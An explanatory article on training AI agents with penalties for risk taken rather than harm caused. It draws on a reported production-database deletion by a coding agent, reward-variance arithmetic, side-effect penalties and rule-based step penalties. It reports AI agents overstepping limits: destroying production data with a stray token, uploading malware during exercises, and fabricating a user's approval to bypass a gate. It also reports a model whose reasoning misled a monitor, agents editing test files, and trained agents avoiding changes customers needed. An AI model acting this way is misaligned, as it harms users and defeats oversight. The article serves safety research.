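# Training AI agents on the risk they take rather than the harm they cause

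## Why results alone teach an agent too little about danger

An AI agent is a computer program, now usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other companies' services. Developers often train agents by letting them attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that end well. Risk-based training also bases the reward on how dangerous the agent's actions were, whether or not they caused damage. It does so because, judged on results alone, an agent that takes a dangerous shortcut and gets away with it looks like one that did the job quickly.

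In April 2026 a coding agent took such a shortcut and deleted a company's production database, the live one that its customers depended on. The company, PocketOS, is a small firm whose software car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, and the fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it hit a mismatch in login credentials. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the firm that hosts PocketOS's systems. That required an access token, and the agent found one in an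 unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token for managing web domains and did not know that it could also delete volumes. In nine seconds, by Crane's count, one request removed the volume and the backups stored on it.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion "would be scoped to staging only". It had not checked whether the two environments shared the volume, and had not read Railway's documentation. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of what led to the act, but a missing check can at least be confirmed from a log. The agent had operating rules, but the one it quoted forbade irreversible commands in git, a version-control program, unless the user asked for them. The wording of that rule doesn't quite cover deleting a volume, though its intent is clear.

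If the guess had been right, the same request, sent with no more knowledge, would have deleted some test data. Crane would have had no incident to post about, and the session would have looked like a quick repair.

*Realized harm* is the damage that occurred in a run. *Risk taken* is the probability and severity of the damage an action could cause, given what the agent knew or could have checked, whether or not damage followed. In the lucky version, the realized harm is close to nothing, but the risk taken is the same as it was on April 24.

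Harm and risk also diverged after the deletion. When Crane wrote about it some thirty hours later, the newest available backup was three months old and rental firms were meeting customers whose bookings they could not find. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reports that the data was later fully recovered, and mentions offsite disaster backups that the company keeps whether or not a customer asks for them. (Techzine reported that months of data could not be fully recovered, but Railway is better placed to know.) The realized harm shrank from three months of lost records to a painful disruption while the agent's conduct stayed the same, so a score based on harm would have depended on when someone computed it.

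Safety researchers call an event a *near miss* when luck, not care, averted the harm. People are bad at judging these events. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in mission success, a near miss or failure. Participants rated the near-miss manager much like the successful one, and both ratings differed significantly from those of the manager who failed. The decisions behind the near miss and the failure were the same, according to the summary in *Management Insights* (2008), yet participants also found the near-miss manager more deserving of promotion. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed failure data to two groups and told only one of them about near misses as well. The near-miss information led people to pick the riskier alternative.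 They felt safer but apparently hadn't revised their estimate of the probability of failure, so the choice is hard to defend as sensible learning from a good record. The habit can shift somewhat. *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, from BYU News, describes a later study in which NASA recognized more near misses when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency.

### How training turns results into habits

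An agent trained by reinforcement learning, which works by trial, score and adjustment, can make the same mistake without any psychology. At each step the agent observes a situation and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new situation and returns a number, the reward. *Combating Deep Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Reinforcement Learning* (Lipton, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) sets out the standard formulation, in which the agent's goal is to maximize the total reward over a run, with later rewards usually counting for a little less than earlier ones.

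An agent's *policy* is its learned rule for choosing actions. For a language-model agent, the policy is in effect the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible continuation, including commands, given everything so far in the run. A *trajectory* is the full record of what the agent observed, did and said during one run. An *outcome reward* is a training score that depends only on how the run ended, such as whether a program passed its tests. Outcome rewards are popular because a script can often compute them, so nobody has to read and judge a long trajectory.

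Training methods differ in how they use the score. One common family works by comparison: the agent makes many attempts, the training program averages their scores, and it then raises the probability of the actions in runs that beat the average and lowers the probability of the actions in runs that fell short. The further a run lies from the average, the harder the push. In the simplest version every action in a good trajectory shares the credit, including the careless ones. Had the PocketOS guess been right, and had the run been a training run, the unverified deletion would have been among the actions that training made more likely. (The incident is no evidence that Claude's training had produced the guess in this way. It only supplies a clear example of the kind of action at issue.)

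### A shortcut worth 0.9 that scores 1.1

Some invented numbers make the problem exact. Suppose an agent can do a task in two ways. The safe route includes a check and earns 1.0. The shortcut skips the check, saves some time and earns 1.1, but one time in 1,000 it causes damage that costs 200. The shortcut's true value is therefore

1.1 − (0.001 × 200) = 0.9,

and the safe route is better by 0.1. Assume for now that the scoring is ideal, so that whenever damage happens the run is charged the full 200.

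Take a batch of 500 shortcut runs. The probability that none of them fails is 0.999^500, or about 61 percent. The possibilities look like this:

| Failures in 500 shortcut runs | Probability | Average score of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 30% | 0.7 |
| 2 | 8% | 0.3 |
| 3 or more | 1% | −0.1 or lower |

No batch of this size can show the shortcut's true value of 0.9. In most batches the shortcut looks better than the safe route, and in a minority it looks far worse than it really is. The errors cancel over very many batches, but each training update uses only the current batch.

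If those 500 shortcut runs are combined with 500 safe ones and nothing fails, the average over all 1,000 is 1.05. Each shortcut run is 0.05 above the average and each safe run 0.05 below, so the update makes the shortcut more likely. If one shortcut run fails, the average drops to 0.85. The other 499 shortcut runs then beat the average by 0.25 each, while the safe runs beat it by only 0.15. The update makes the shortcut less likely only because the failed run is 199.75 below the average, which outweighs the other 499 shortcut runs combined.

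What the agent learns about danger therefore depends entirely on one enormous negative score, and engineers tend to remove such scores because they make training unstable. If they set a minimum score of −1, the shortcut's long-run average becomes about 1.098. The shortcut then looks better than the safe route however long training goes on, even when failures are counted.

Without a floor, training on results does eventually work, but it takes many runs. About 3,000 shortcut runs give a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, but ranking the two routes correctly takes more. The damage in a single shortcut run has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 200 × √(0.001 × 0.999), about 6.3. Averaging over 500 runs reduces the typical error to 0.28, still nearly three times the 0.1 gap between the routes. Reducing the error to half the gap takes about 16,000 shortcut runs.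 If the failure is rarer and worse, with a one-in-a-million chance of 200,000 in damage, the true value of the shortcut is still 0.9, but the number of runs needed rises to about 16 million.

### Charging for the risk instead of the failure

The alternative is to subtract a penalty of 0.2 (0.001 × 200) from every shortcut run, with nothing extra for a run that fails. The shortcut then scores 0.9 every time. The average penalty is unchanged and the sampling noise is gone, so one run of each kind is enough to rank them.

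This works beyond the toy case. Write D for the damage in a run, and C for the damage one should expect given the situation and the action chosen. C has the same average as D, so training pushes in the same direction on average whichever of them it subtracts from the reward. The spread of D, measured as variance (the standard deviation squared), splits into two parts:

Var(D) = Var(C) + the average of Var(D given situation and action).

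The first part comes from some actions being more dangerous than others, which is what the agent should learn, and the second comes from luck. Penalizing the agent by C keeps the first part and removes the second. In the example, every shortcut run carries the same risk, so the entire variance of about 40 among those runs comes from luck.

Statisticians call this Rao-Blackwellization, after a theorem that C. R. Rao and David Blackwell proved separately in the 1940s. The theorem concerns estimating an unknown quantity from data. Averaging a crude estimate over whatever a sufficient summary of the data leaves open gives a new estimate with the same expected value and no more variance. People also use the name more loosely, as here, for replacing any random quantity with its conditional average.

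The risk estimate has to be accurate, and most of the practical difficulty lies in making it so. In the example, the shortcut would be worth taking if it failed less than once in 2,000 runs, since 0.1 divided by 200 is 0.0005. The estimate can therefore be too low by almost a factor of two before the ranking flips. If it is too low by a factor of four, at 1 in 4,000, the penalty is 0.05, the shortcut scores 1.05, and training reinforces it in every batch instead of in 61 percent of them. More runs don't average this error out, because it is the same each time. An estimate that is too high doesn't change this ranking, but the same exaggeration applied to a risk worth taking would train the agent to avoid useful work.

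Penalizing risk thus replaces noise with possible bias, and whether that helps depends on where the risk estimate comes from. Someone who looked only at the 500 clean runs would estimate the risk at about zero, so the penalty would be about zero too. The gain comes from knowledge those runs lack: a written rule, an understanding of how the system works, a person's judgment, or a safety critic, which is a learned model that predicts the probability of future failure from a situation and an action. Sometimes a rough estimate is enough. Checking whether a volume also serves the production system takes an agent very little effort, while deleting the wrong one could destroy a company's records, so the estimate could be wrong by a wide margin and still favor checking. The toy shortcut requires a more accurate estimate because its benefits and drawbacks nearly balance.

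### When more data does not help

In the arithmetic so far, we have assumed that failures happen in training at their true rate and that the score includes them, but often neither is true. Outcome training can miss a danger because the harm is rare, because the training environment cannot produce it, or because nobody records it. More data helps only when the harm is missed because it is rare.

Lipton and colleagues showed on small problems that an agent can learn to avoid a danger and then return to it. They trained deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the total future reward of each available action. One of their test environments, Adventure Seeker, puts a player on a hill. The player earns more the higher it stands, but a step too far in either direction sends it over the edge and ends the episode. The obvious and correct strategy is to climb to some threshold, then step back.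 The networks quickly found a nearly optimal threshold, but as training continued they alternated between that strategy and walking right until they fell. The rate of falls settled at a constant level despite further training.

Lipton and colleagues' explanation is that a policy that avoids the edge also stops producing data about it. Falls become a tiny share of the network's training data, and since the network uses the same parameters for all situations, its estimates near the edge can drift while it learns about other things. Storing a separate value for every situation would prevent this forgetting, but it is impractical for large problems. These are toy experiments from 2016 with a single algorithm, so they can't be used to estimate how often today's language-model agents forget dangers in this way. But the same problem could arise wherever an agent generates its own training data,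 because the better it avoids a danger, the less its data contain about that danger. More runs can make up for the rarity of failures if the agent keeps training on the failures they produce.

A training environment that cannot produce the harm is a different matter. Developers have every reason to train agents in sandboxes, sealed copies of real systems where mistakes cost nothing. But if the sandbox has no production database, the shortcut's failure rate inside it is zero. Its average score is 1.1 with no noise whatever, and 16 million runs will confirm the figure. Small differences between the copy and the real system can be enough. According to Abdelwahab, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, while the same deletion sent through the programming interface, as the PocketOS agent sent it, took effect at once. An agent trained in a sandbox modeled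 on the dashboard would have learned that deleting a volume is a reversible step. (Railway has since given the programming interface the same 48 hours.)

Some harm caused during training also never affects the score. The outcome reward for a coding task usually comes from that task's own tests. A script that checked whether the staging task now ran would have had no reason to look at the production database, and could have given the PocketOS run full marks. Harm can also occur after the run is scored, as when an agent leaves a password in a public file and a thief uses it months later. Additional runs only add more uncounted damage. Wider checks and longer waits help, but they take more work and time. Lipton and colleagues propose a second network that predicts catastrophe a few steps ahead, but it has the same problem because it relies on a detector that labels each catastrophe as it occurs.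 An impact sensor can detect a car crash, but a deleted record or leaked password triggers no comparable signal unless someone has thought to build a detector for it.

When harm is merely rare, penalizing risk gives the same average as penalizing failures, but sooner. If the sandbox cannot produce the harm, or nobody records it, the average outcome is wrong, at 1.1, and the risk penalty of 0.2 corrects it to 0.9. This benefit is larger than the Rao-Blackwell argument implies, but it is harder to verify, because no number of runs in such a sandbox can show whether 0.2 was the right figure.

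Whoever sets the figure also has to decide which facts the probability is conditional on. The deletion on April 24 was certain to hit production, given what that volume held and what that token could do. It was uncertain only to an agent that had not checked those facts. Risk taken, as defined above, depends on what the agent knew or could have checked, and in this case the probability based on what it knew is very different from the probability based on what it could have checked.

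## Deciding what counts as a risk taken

Deleting a file that nobody needs does no harm, but it can still be reckless, depending on what the agent knew. Suppose an agent has to free space on a full disk and finds a large file called customers_old, which nobody needs. In one case, the agent searches the company's code and settings for anything that uses the file, finds nothing, and deletes it. In another, it deletes the file based only on its name. In a third, it can't check whether the file is needed, because the programs that might use it run on machines the agent can't read, and it deletes the file anyway.

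Someone who knows that the file is unneeded would put the probability of harm at zero for all three deletions. To tell them apart, we need the probability of harm given what the agent had seen when it acted. Suppose 1 in 20 files that look like this are still in use, and a search reveals 9 in 10 of those. Suppose also that deleting a file in use counts as a loss of 1,000, and searching as a loss of 1.

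| What the agent did | Actual damage | Expected damage, given what it had seen | Saving from searching first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searched, then deleted | 0 | about 5 | already made |
| Guessed from the name | 0 | 50 | 44 |
| Deleted with no means of checking | 0 | 50 | none possible |

The 44 is the difference between the average loss from guessing, which is 50, and the average loss from always searching first, which is 6. An agent that searches first loses 1 for the search and an average of 5 for the files in use that the search fails to reveal (0.05 × 0.1 × 1,000).

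The words "could have checked" in the definition of risk taken work better as a statement about the agent's alternatives than about what a check would have found. Before the lucky guesser knew what a search would show, it could have run one at a loss of 1, and it gave up an expected gain of 44 by not doing so. On this reading, the PocketOS agent did equally badly whether or not its guess was right. Scoring agents on what a check would have found also gives a sensible answer for PocketOS, since a check would have shown that the volume served production. But it would reward the lucky guesser for its luck. A search would have found no problem, so the guesser's expected damage would drop to about 5, and it would score as well as the agent that searched.

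The agent that had no way to check took the same risk as the guesser, but it didn't skip a check. Whether it was reckless depends on what else it could have done. Asking the file's owner would probably have led to a loss far smaller than 50. If nobody answers and the full disk is about to stop a hospital's booking system, deleting the file may be the best option left.

An agent's stated beliefs can also differ from the evidence it had seen. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. Yet when Anthropic showed separate copies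 of the model the same tool outputs one at a time, without the preceding context, the copies were much more likely to read the outputs as signs of a real system.

If the risk were estimated from the model's stated belief, it would have been close to zero. Training on that estimate would reward an agent for believing whatever made its next step look harmless. Anthropic ran into a similar problem with monitoring. A monitor that read the model's reasoning would have missed the incident, because the reasoning persuaded the monitor that the environment was simulated. It seems safer to have someone else estimate the risk from the evidence the agent had. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was closer to the file guesser. It recognized that its target was a real company, assumed that the exercise covered it, and almost never questioned that assumption.

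### Good conduct and good results

Conduct and result can combine in four ways:

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful conduct** | The search is clean and nobody needs the file. Outcome reward gets this right. | The search misses a program that uses the file. Outcome reward punishes good conduct. |
| **Careless conduct** | The guess is right. Outcome reward reinforces bad conduct. | The guess is wrong. Outcome reward gets this right, if anyone records the damage. |

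With the numbers above, 950 of every 1,000 guesses end well, while only about 5 of every 1,000 careful runs end badly. Most of the runs that outcome reward scores wrongly are therefore guesses that ended well.

Risk-based training gets all four cells right if its risk estimate is accurate. If the estimate is too high, the training penalizes careful work whatever the result. If the estimate omits a danger, the training fails to penalize careless runs, including those that end in damage, which outcome reward would have penalized, so the damage record is worth keeping. Damage after a careful run may also mean that the search has a gap and the estimate needs revising, even though the agent did nothing wrong.

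A single run may not show which row it belongs in. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model eventually realized that it was attacking real systems and stopped at once. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, it went on attacking in most of the runs, so the original stop may also have been luck rather than care.

### Whose harm, how bad and how soon

Research on safe reinforcement learning offers limited guidance on which harms to count. *Modeling Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Villalobos-Arias, Martin and colleagues, 2023) catalogued 178 dangers in 72 papers. Of these, 148 mainly threatened the agent itself, such as a robot falling over or a car running out of fuel, and 127 had an immediate effect on the agent's score. None of the 143 dangers whose frequency the reviewers could judge was rarer than 1 in 100. By contrast, the dangers that concern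 a company using a coding agent are rare, fall on other people, and can take months to appear. Developers may be able to borrow the methods in those papers, but they will have to make their own list of harms.

Training an agent on risk also requires deciding how bad each harm is. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues rate severity by the worst that could happen, on a scale that runs from none through minor inconvenience, repairable damage and permanent damage to death or destruction. This scale ranks harms, but setting penalties requires a number for each one. If the penalty for losing customers_old were 20 instead of 1,000, the average penalty would be 1 for guessing and 1.1 for searching first, so guessing would be sensible rather than careless.

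The period matters because reinforcement learning usually discounts the future. At 1 percent per step, a loss 500 steps away counts for less than 1 percent of its size, so a theft that long after a password leak barely affects the score, even if someone records it. Penalizing the leak when it happens avoids the discount. Someone still has to decide how far ahead to look, and a password the company changes next week is less dangerous than one it never changes.

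Finally, the penalty needs an alternative to compare the action with. Doing nothing can serve as that alternative, but it isn't always safe or useful. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company released only to selected partners, describes a test that accounts for this. The agent is partway through a task that is hard to finish without side effects, under time pressure and with nobody to ask. It fails if it does something destructive or gives up without properly looking for a safe way to finish. Mythos Preview was destructive 0.3 percent of the time and ineffective another 0.5 percent. The test counts destructive actions even though they do no real damage, because another model simulates the results of the agent's commands.

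### Four kinds of measure

Driving has a simple measure of closeness to a hazard. Time to collision is the number of seconds until one car hits the car in front if both keep their present speeds:

time to collision = gap ÷ (speed of the car behind − speed of the car in front)

If a car doing 25 meters per second is 20 meters behind one doing 20, the time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, or 20 ÷ 5 = 4 seconds. A developer can penalize values below some threshold without waiting for a crash. But a gap of 120 meters closing at 30 meters per second also gives 4 seconds, though a collision at six times the closing speed involves 36 times the energy. And if both cars are doing 30 meters per second, 5 meters apart, the formula predicts no collision because the gap isn't closing. Yet if the front car brakes at 6 meters per second squared, and the driver behind takes a second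 to react and then brakes equally hard, the cars collide a third of a second after the driver behind starts braking.

Software has no obvious equivalent of the gap. Counting the commands that separate an agent from a disaster would measure how exposed the agent was more than how it behaved, because any agent with PocketOS's token was one request away from one, however carefully it worked.

A skipped check is better evidence of conduct, and a log can often confirm it. Anthropic's coding tests, for instance, score agents separately on verifying their assumptions and on avoiding destructive actions. The measure fails when no check is possible, as with the unreadable machines, and an agent can pass by running a search and ignoring the result. It also treats a skipped check on a scratch file the same as one on a customer database unless someone accounts for the stakes.

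Judging risk by whether an action can be undone accounts for some of the stakes. It doesn't distinguish between the three deletions of customers_old, though, because the file is equally gone each time. It also misses harm done by reversible actions. If an agent switches off a booking system and switches it back on an hour later, the setting is restored, but nobody could use the system to book during that hour.

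An estimated probability of harm can use all of this information, and multiplying it by severity gives a penalty. Of the four measures, only this one can both distinguish the careful deletion from the guess and quantify the difference in risk. However, the estimate can't account for information the estimator lacks. For instance, an estimator working from PocketOS's own notes would have rated the company's token as fairly harmless.

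### A penalty for lost options

In 2018 a group at DeepMind tried to put a number on lost options without listing every forbidden act. The method, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) describe in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracts a penalty from the task reward at every step. A state here is one complete arrangement of the agent's world, and the penalty compares the current state with a baseline state:

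penalty = β × the average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(current, s), 0)

In the simplest version, R is 1 if the agent can get from one state to the other and 0 if it can't. β sets the penalty's weight. Suppose a small world has ten states, all reachable from the baseline. If the agent breaks a vase and can now reach only six, the average loss is 0.4. Earlier methods penalized the agent only for being unable to get back to the baseline, so the penalty was the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

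Much depends on the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues tested several in gridworlds, which are toy environments made of squares, and scaled the scores so that 1 meant the desired behavior and 0 the undesired one. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. When the baseline was the starting state, the eaten sushi counted as a lost option, so the agent took the sushi off the belt to stop the person from eating it. That agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

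Another gridworld rewards the agent for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. Krakovna and colleagues also tried a baseline in which the agent had never acted, so the vase was broken. After the agent rescued the vase, it kept being penalized for the difference between the two worlds. In several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward, then put the vase back on the belt and let it break. Those versions scored 0, compared with 0.98 with no penalty.

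Both problems went away when the baseline was the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing for just the latest step. The agent is then penalized only once for each change, when it makes it. Since a vase placed on a belt breaks only later, the method also projects both states forward, with the agent idle, and compares what happens. (Formal definitions of counterfactual harm also rely on comparison with what would otherwise have happened.) With this baseline, relative reachability did well in both environments and in a third, where the agent had to avoid pushing a box irreversibly into a corner.

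These results are weaker than they sound. Krakovna and colleagues chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on the behavior they wanted, using a score the agent never observed. This shows a suitable weight exists, but a developer without such a score would have to find it some other way. The exact calculation also requires a perfect simulator and the reachability of every state from every other, and the group says it is impractical beyond gridworlds. Doing nothing can be a bad baseline even for one step. An idle driver on a winding road crashes, so a driving agent compared with that baseline would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Doing nothing may be a similarly bad baseline for a software agent halfway through moving a database.

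Alexander Turner and colleagues generalized the method in 2019. Their penalty, attainable utility, measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of other goals. It did about as well as the earlier method in the same gridworlds. In 2020 Turner and others used a version of it in SafeLife, a much larger grid game, with one randomly generated goal instead of a set. But nobody can list the states of a company's cloud account, so an agent that works there needs a measure that doesn't depend on such a list.

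### Anthropic's definition of reckless tool use

In 2026 Anthropic used a language model to judge reversibility from transcripts. For its audit of Mythos Preview, an investigator model ran 2,300 sessions designed to draw out bad behavior, and a judge model scored each on several dozen measures. One measure, reckless tool use, covers consequential actions that an agent takes to carry out a request but that go further than the user asked and "could cause hard-to-reverse side effects". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published that September, has the same wording.

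Because this definition uses the word "could", the PocketOS deletion was reckless whether or not the volume served production, and a shortcut that did not fail can score as badly as one that did. Another example is an incident in the Mythos Preview card, in which an early version of the model posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's intent. Perhaps no outsider read it, but taking the page down wouldn't have proved that.

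The requirement that the action go beyond the request is harder to defend as a general test of risk. A user who asks an agent to free disk space has arguably asked it to delete files, so the agent that guessed about customers_old may have stayed within the request. An agent that searched thoroughly and then deleted a file nobody had mentioned might have gone beyond it. The definition includes neither the probability of harm nor whether the agent checked, and it doesn't specify whose information matters. The Mythos Preview card explains in a footnote that "reckless" generally implies nothing about the model's own reasoning or assessment of risk. Leaving those out removes the incentive to hold convenient beliefs, but it also makes it harder to distinguish an agent that guessed from one that could not have known of the danger.

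Anthropic built the measure to compare models and warns that the absolute values of some audit scores are hard to interpret because they depend on the chosen scenarios. A developer who wanted to train on such a score would have to decide what a score of 3 means and how much task reward it should cancel.

The September audit also has narrower measures that require less judgment. One is approval-gate bypass, which means taking an action without the human approval it requires. In principle, a program can check the log for the approval without estimating any probability. But in one case from Anthropic's internal use, Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval for a deletion and supplied a quotation that the user had never written.

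## Penalizing dangerous steps that a rule can detect

The simplest signal for risk comes from a program that checks each action against a list of rules and penalizes every forbidden one, however the run ends. For the customers_old file, a rule could forbid deleting any file before searching for programs that use it. An agent that guesses from the name that the file is unused and deletes it without searching would then get the same penalty whether or not the guess was right. Once someone has written the rule, applying it doesn't require estimating a probability or reading a trajectory.

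In *RLVP*, Li and Shi (2026) train language-model agents with penalties for bad steps that a rule can detect. Li works at Pine AI, whose agent phones companies and handles customer service for its users. Such an agent may settle a billing dispute sooner if it calls someone who has refused contact, phones outside business hours or skips a bank's identity check. A reward for settling the dispute would reinforce all three. Li and Shi argue that a program can easily detect such steps, whereas judging whether a half-finished phone call is going well is about as hard as making the call. They therefore recommend first penalizing bad steps with rules, and rewarding progress only where a program can verify it.

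### A separate score for each step

The method keeps two scores, which Li and Shi call channels. The first is the ordinary outcome reward for the whole run. The second comes from a program that checks each action against the state of the environment just before it. The program penalizes each action that breaks a rule and credits each action that a rule requires, such as reading a file before overwriting it.

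The penalty applies only to the tokens, or fragments of text, that make up the dangerous action. Training can therefore make a careless deletion less likely while still rewarding the rest of a successful run.

Training programs usually rescale scores by subtracting their average and often dividing by their spread. Li and Shi rescale the outcome reward and the step scores separately before combining them, so that the outcome reward doesn't outweigh the rarer step scores. This separation seems to matter, because on a set of file-handling tasks, adding the step scores into a single total doubled the number of runs the agent needed to reach a given success rate.

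Rescaling can prevent penalties from reflecting severity. If the program divides by the channel's own spread, the size of a penalty matters only relative to the other step scores in the batch. When only one kind of violation occurs in the batch, a penalty of 1 therefore has the same effect as a penalty of 1,000.

### Why identical results teach nothing

Li and Shi use group-relative training, a version of the comparison method in which every run in a group attempts the same task. A run's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's average. If every run earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group.

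With a pass-or-fail reward, this happens whenever all the runs fail or all of them pass. Early in training, failure is the more common case. On the file-handling tasks, 65 percent of the updates under outcome reward alone were useless because every run in the group had failed. Later, groups in which every run passes become more common, and shortcuts that did not cause a failure go unnoticed in them. If three runs check before deleting and a fourth guesses correctly, all four pass and the guess is not penalized.

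Li and Shi illustrate the remedy with four attempts to fix a bug, all of which fail the final test. The table uses invented values of 0.5 for a credit and 1 for a penalty, without rescaling.

| What the agent did | Advantage from outcome | Step score | Advantage from step score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran the tests | 0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Made measurable progress | 0 | +0.5 | +0.75 |
| Ran a destructive command | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |
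| Edited the test files | 0 | −1 | −0.75 |

The average step score is −0.25, which gives the advantages in the last column. The advantages would be the same if all four runs had passed.

In general, write O for a run's outcome reward, Φ for its step score and w for the weight on the step score. The variance of the combined reward within a group is

Var(O + wΦ) = Var(O) + w² Var(Φ) + 2w Cov(O, Φ).

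Variance measures how much the runs differ, and covariance (Cov) measures whether runs with better outcomes tend to have better step scores. When all the outcomes are equal, the first and last terms are zero, so all of the signal comes from the step scores. In the table, with w set to 1, the remaining term is 0.5625.

Li and Shi used real software bugs to test the case where every run fails, with an 8-billion-parameter model that could fix almost none of them. Under outcome reward alone, the agent took about 1.5 productive actions per run throughout training. With step scores, the number rose to 6.5 in one training run and 11.4 in another, but the agent still fixed no bugs. Part of that rise is expected, since the step scores gave credit for running tests and making edits. But the agent also repeated failed commands less often, which earned no credit.

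The covariance term is a problem when a shortcut works. Suppose two runs take a shortcut and pass, while two careful runs fail. If passing earns 1 and the penalty for the shortcut is 1, all four totals are 0, so the penalty has removed the training signal. If the penalty is 0.5, training still favors the shortcut. Only a penalty above 1 favors the careful runs. Applying the penalty only to the offending step protects the other steps, but at that step the reward still encourages the shortcut while the penalty discourages it.

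Li and Shi largely avoid this problem by focusing on *outcome-neutral* rules, where keeping or breaking the rule doesn't determine whether the agent solves the task. But they also point out that breaking such rules often raises apparent success. To the extent that it does, the rules aren't neutral during training, and the size of the penalty matters a lot.

### Fewer violations from an agent that rarely succeeds

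The most realistic test of the penalty used TerminalBench, a benchmark where an agent types commands into a real computer system inside a sealed container. The rules flagged destructive commands, such as those that delete a database or a folder and everything in it. Li and Shi trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, five times with the penalty and five without. These repeated runs, known as seeds, show how much of a result is due to chance.

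| Average over five seeds | Outcome reward only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per run | 3.71 | 0.66 |
| Task success | 0.122 | 0.097 |
| Productive actions per run | about 4 | about 13 |

Violations fell almost sixfold, and every seed trained with the penalty had fewer than any seed trained without it. The rate also fell, from about one violation per productive action to about one per twenty, so the drop was not due to the agent doing less.

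The success figures are little evidence of how much the penalty hurts performance. Li and Shi correctly call them statistically equal, but five seeds with this much variation are too few to rule out a large difference. A rough calculation from the reported spreads puts the true effect anywhere between a loss of 0.13 and a gain of 0.08, so the penalty could have halved the agent's success rate without the experiment detecting it.

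Success rates were also very low in both groups, so the result is weak evidence about capable agents. An agent that fails nine tasks in ten rarely gets any reward from a destructive shortcut, so the penalty has almost no reward to outweigh. A capable agent may use the same command because it works, and that is when the covariance term causes trouble. Li and Shi expect the benefit to carry over, and they call testing a highly capable model an important next step.

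They do have results from an agent that usually succeeds, on system-administration and customer-service tasks they built themselves. The rules required the agent to verify a precondition before acting, to read something before changing it, and not to repeat a request that someone had just refused. Agents trained only on outcomes solved the tasks but broke a rule in nearly every run. With the full method, violations fell to almost none and success stayed high, for models from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. This is better evidence that an agent can be careful and still succeed, though the designers knew every danger in advance.

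### The inaction trap

An agent can avoid every penalty by doing nothing. If nothing else in training rewards it for working, that is the best policy available, and Li and Shi call the resulting collapse the *inaction trap*. They give four design rules for avoiding it and for making penalties effective:

1. Penalize a specific action that a program can detect, never a lack of progress. An agent that pays for unproductive steps can save the money by taking no steps.
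2. Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act, and use the penalty only to influence how the agent acts.
3. Pair each penalty with a credit for the compliant action, so that the agent learns what to do instead.
4. Make sure the agent sometimes takes the compliant action during training, and that it can't earn the credit or dodge the penalty by a trick.

The evidence for the second rule comes from theorem proving. Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. One version of the training penalized every erroneous step and gave no reward for progress or for the outcome. The success rate collapsed to essentially zero on all three seeds. When they added a reward for progress to the penalty, the success rate still collapsed on two seeds but reached 100% on the third. Versions with no penalty did not collapse on any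 seed.

This shows that the problem can occur, but not how likely a sensible safety penalty is to cause it. Even a good prover makes errors while searching for a proof, so penalizing errors penalizes the search itself, but an agent can complete most tasks without dropping a database.

Keeping an outcome reward may not stop an agent from avoiding necessary actions. In an airline customer-service benchmark, Li and Shi applied generic rules such as confirming before making a change. Within a few rounds of training, the agent learned to avoid risky changes altogether, including those that customers needed. Rules taken from the airline's own policy, such as looking up a reservation before modifying it, did not cause this avoidance, but on average they didn't beat outcome reward alone. In one comparison, outcome reward alone raised the agent's score from 0.09 to 0.50, while rules about what the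 policy permits raised it from 0.10 to 0.35. Such rules may therefore reduce performance in ways that the TerminalBench experiment could not have revealed.

To test the third and fourth design rules, Li and Shi removed parts of the method and retrained the agents. Agents trained with the penalty but without the credit or example runs were not reliably both successful and compliant. The full method produced agents that were both, consistently across five seeds. It starts training with a few scripted example runs of compliant behavior and phases out the step scores once the agent rarely breaks the rules.

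The demonstrations matter because a credit can only reinforce something the agent already does sometimes. Li and Shi built a task in which the agent had to read an access file and request permission before writing to a protected file. If it skipped either step, the system reported success but wrote nothing. The untrained model never read the access file, even when its prompt contained the rule. Every method that relied on rewards alone finished with a success rate of zero, while adding a single demonstration raised the rate to 100% on new instances of the task. Penalties have the same limitation, because if every run in a group skips a check, all of them receive the same penalty and their advantages are again zero.

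Phasing out the step scores is harder to assess. On the file-handling tasks, it prevented the agent from padding its runs with unnecessary compliant actions. But if breaking a rule helps the agent succeed, further training on outcomes alone will reward breaking it. Lipton and colleagues' agents drifted back to the cliff edge after learning to avoid it, and an agent that is no longer penalized could similarly drift back to a shortcut. Developers who phase out a penalty therefore need to keep counting violations.

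### Dangers that nobody listed

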